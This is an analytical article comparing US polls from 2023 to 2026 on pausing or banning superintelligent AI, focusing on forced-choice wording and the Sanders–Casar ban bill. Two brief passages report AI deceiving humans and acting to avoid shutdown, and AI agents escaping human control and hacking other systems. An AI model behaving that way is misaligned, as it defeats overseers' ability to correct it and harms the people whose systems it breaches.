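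Selective publication is harder to check, because outsiders can't count the polls that were never released. AIPI included the 72% for slowing down in its launch release, but gave the 49% for an enforced pause only in the linked results. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities, too, may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results.

Support for slowing or pausing AI exceeded opposition in polls by AIPI, YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute. These organisations have different aims, and the Sentience Institute is interested in protecting AI systems as well as restraining them. But none of them campaigns for faster AI development, so a poll paid for by someone who does would be a tougher test of this finding.

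### Broad support, low priority

In September 2023, the month of AIPI's poll, AI Impacts reported that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue, citing Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. This is compatible with AIPI's 63%, because a voter can support any number of policies but only one problem can be the most important. Someone who worries more about rent, healthcare and crime can sincerely want superintelligence prevented and still not mention AI when Gallup asks.

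Answers also changed when pollsters put AI alongside other dangers. In Public First's March poll, 56% were worried about AI, but it ranked sixth out of seven dangers. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. They also found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Since 51% of the same population supported a pause, at least 23% must have supported it without worrying much.

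This gives politicians less reason to act on the 63%, because they lose few votes by ignoring a policy that most voters favour if hardly any of those voters base their vote on it. AIPI attributed the low ranking to AI having had only "moderate impacts" so far, which implies that voters would care more once it affected them more.

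## What polls of 2025 and 2026 found about banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and covered superintelligence in much more detail than AIPI's single question had. It found that 64% wanted companies either to hold off on superhuman AI until they could show that it was safe and under control, or never to build it at all. It also found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, while only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

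The 64% combines two groups. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, found that 30% said never to superhuman AI, which leaves about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. AIPI's 2023 question, as reported, couldn't separate these groups. Respondents were more relaxed about "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled people across a wide range of tasks and is roughly what others call AGI. 17% said never to that, and 40% wanted to wait until it was controllable and safe. People seem to distinguish AGI from superintelligence when a pollster explains the difference.

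Opposition was stronger among people who knew more about what AI can do. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on AI's current abilities, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, against 49% of low scorers. But some of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid a shutdown. Anyone who had followed the alarming news about AI would do well on those questions, so the choice of questions probably produced some of the link between knowledge and opposition.

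The survey accompanied the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, whose signatories included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had scientific consensus and public buy-in. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among its backers. Because the statement would allow superintelligence eventually, it is closer to the view of the 34% than to that of the 30%. There was little public buy-in, since only 16% of the adults surveyed wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or faster.

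Respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately and could support as many as they liked. 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, but respondents didn't have to say whether they preferred a pause to regulation.

### Making voters choose

In June 2026, AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points. Three questions each asked voters to choose between two policies. Pollsters call this a forced choice, although these voters could also answer "not sure". The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes the full wording.

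| Policy | How the questions described it |
|---|---|
| No regulation | AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements", and only users would answer for illegal activity |
| Mandatory standards | Companies would have to apply "safety measures and security standards" to their leading models, with guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or "evading human control" |
| Ban | Building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe |

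Standards won both of their contests, and the ban beat only the absence of regulation.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

The 63% support for a ban matches the 2023 figure by coincidence and does not replicate it, because the questions differed. The 2023 question was whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The 2026 ban covered any system more powerful than those of June 2026, including one only slightly better than the chatbots already on sale. It was also temporary, so someone who looks forward to superintelligence could support it as a precaution. Voters in 2026 were comparing the ban with no regulation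 at all, which few of them wanted.

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. If all 1,007 voters answered both questions, as the toplines indicate, at least 42% (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards, though some of them may have been unsure in the second case. Since 66% chose standards over the ban, and 63% and 66% add up to 129%, at least 29% must have chosen both the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban. Those answers are consistent, because these voters considered a ban better than no regulation but worse than standards.

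The AI Policy Institute concludes much the same, that the 63% reflects "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This is a restrained reading from an organisation that campaigns for caution, but it also suits one that wants to promote standards. A group campaigning for a ban could say just as accurately that most voters would accept one if Congress failed to agree on anything milder.

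The same poll included a version of this experiment about data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose not to allow new data centres in their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers. This 19-point drop was less than half the drop for the AI ban, perhaps because many people object to a nearby data centre whatever rules apply to the software inside it.

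The data-centre questions also show how a forced choice can mislead. The AI Policy Institute wrote that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre if it comes with guardrails. The only other policy offered in that question was a data centre without guardrails, so voters could refuse one only by saying they weren't sure. When refusal was an option, 44% of Democrats supported the data centre with guardrails and 44% refused, while 54% of Republicans supported it.

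### Were the standards too attractive?

A forced choice is a good test of support for a ban only if the alternative is realistic. The standards in AIPI's question would require guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control. Many people who want a ban doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails for a system much smarter than its makers. A voter with that doubt might still choose standards, because the question describes what the guardrails would do without mentioning that they might fail. Fewer voters would probably have chosen standards if the question had said only that companies would have to try to build such guardrails.

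The descriptions also left out drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of these three includes an argument for or against either policy. Elsewhere in the survey, AIPI included critics' warnings about red tape and slower innovation, and support for safety reviews and testing still ranged from 59% to 71%. Support for standards over no regulation might therefore have been lower than 78% if voters had read those warnings first, but hardly by enough to reverse a 70-point lead.

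Standards and a ban are also compatible. Congress could require safeguards for today's models and prohibit more powerful ones, but voters who wanted both could choose only one. The 21% is the share who preferred the ban to standards, which is smaller than the share who would vote for a ban.

One statement in the survey came closer to the subject of the 2023 question: that AI companies shouldn't build systems smarter than humans until they can "demonstrate they can control them". 82% of voters agreed and 8% disagreed, with nearly the same level of agreement among Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%). Agreement bias may have raised the overall figure, because voters only had to agree or disagree. The preceding item also presented it as fact that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it becomes more powerful.

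Even so, an 82% majority is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the 66% who preferred standards to a ban. Under the statement, companies could keep improving their models up to human level, and beyond it if they showed they could control them. People can agree with that whether they expect companies to show this next year or never.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Their bill, announced in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit its development and deployment and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician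 to call for an outright ban.

The bill would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill later in September, and it had not become law by early December. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar saw a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

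Within a week of the announcement, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress released a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams reported support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans. The article only paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether voters read arguments on both sides or learned who had sponsored the bill. Seeing Sanders's name might have changed some Republicans' answers.

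How the pollster described superintelligence also matters, because the bill's definition is broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches humans is AGI, not superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president thought could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If so, the permanent ban might cover a product that people were already using.

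Sanders's own description, also in Axios, was much narrower: "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond our control. Voters who had that in mind may not have wanted to ban AI that only matches humans. In the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier, only 17% wanted expert-level AI never to be developed. The 68% therefore does not show support for everything the bill's definition covers.

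### Why 68% and 21% can both be right

A voter who prefers mandatory standards to a ban, and a ban to no new rules, could consistently support the Sanders–Casar bill if rejecting it means leaving AI unregulated, and in AIPI's poll choose a ban over no regulation and then standards over a ban. If opinion was similar in the two polls, at least a third of likely voters would both support the bill and prefer standards to AIPI's ban, because the two shares (68% and 66%) add up to 134%.

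The two polls also tested different bans. Under the bill, the pause on advanced AI would end once the regulator had rules in place, so people who wanted standards would eventually get them. Only superintelligence would stay illegal. AIPI's ban would have stopped every more powerful system until research proved it safe, with no regulator and no standards for existing models. Because Data for Progress asked about the pause and the permanent ban together, its result doesn't show which one attracted people, or whether some supporters disliked one but accepted it to get the other.

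Opinion may also have shifted between June and September. By September, Common Dreams noted, there were a growing number of reports of AI agents escaping human control and hacking into other computer systems. But the gap between 68% and 21% could have arisen without any change in opinion, because AIPI got results 42 points apart for one ban within a single survey.

The 68% is more relevant to a politician if Congress's only choice is the bill or nothing. If Congress could instead pass a credible bill to impose safety standards, AIPI's 66% to 21% result suggests that most voters would prefer that bill, and supporters of a ban would have to persuade them that standards won't work.

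### Other polls of late 2025 and 2026

Later polls also found less support for stopping AI when people could choose a milder option. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, adults chose among four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, in line with the CBS News poll that month. Many of the 47% might have supported a pause if Quinnipiac had asked about it separately, as the Future of Life Institute did.

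Support for safety standards remained high when the question mentioned a drawback. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. But people who already want AI to slow down would hardly see that as a drawback. A question that mentioned higher prices or delayed medical treatments would be a harder test of support.

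Support for caution may also weaken when it could mean losing a technological lead to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2024 Public First poll, Dupont and colleagues found that only 35% favored developing AI responsibly even if that let countries like China take the lead, while 43% wanted the United States to stay at the frontier. Public First asked people to weigh caution against losing the lead, but this wording may explain only part of the difference, because the polls were more than a year apart and sampled different populations.

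The AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September 2026 used a panel that researchers recruit by random selection, not an opt-in panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The poll is good evidence that the unease in other polls isn't just a product of opt-in panels, but it doesn't measure support for a ban.

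No pollster seems to have repeated AIPI's 2023 wording. The closest recent question came from Bryson Gillette's survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined in the survey as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

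The 58% and the 68% from Data for Progress cannot be compared with the 63% from 2023 to show whether opposition fell or rose, because the polls asked different questions. A libertarian might oppose companies building superintelligence but not want the government to prevent it, while someone else might want a government laboratory to build it instead. Measuring a trend would require asking the 2023 question again, word for word, of a similar sample of voters.
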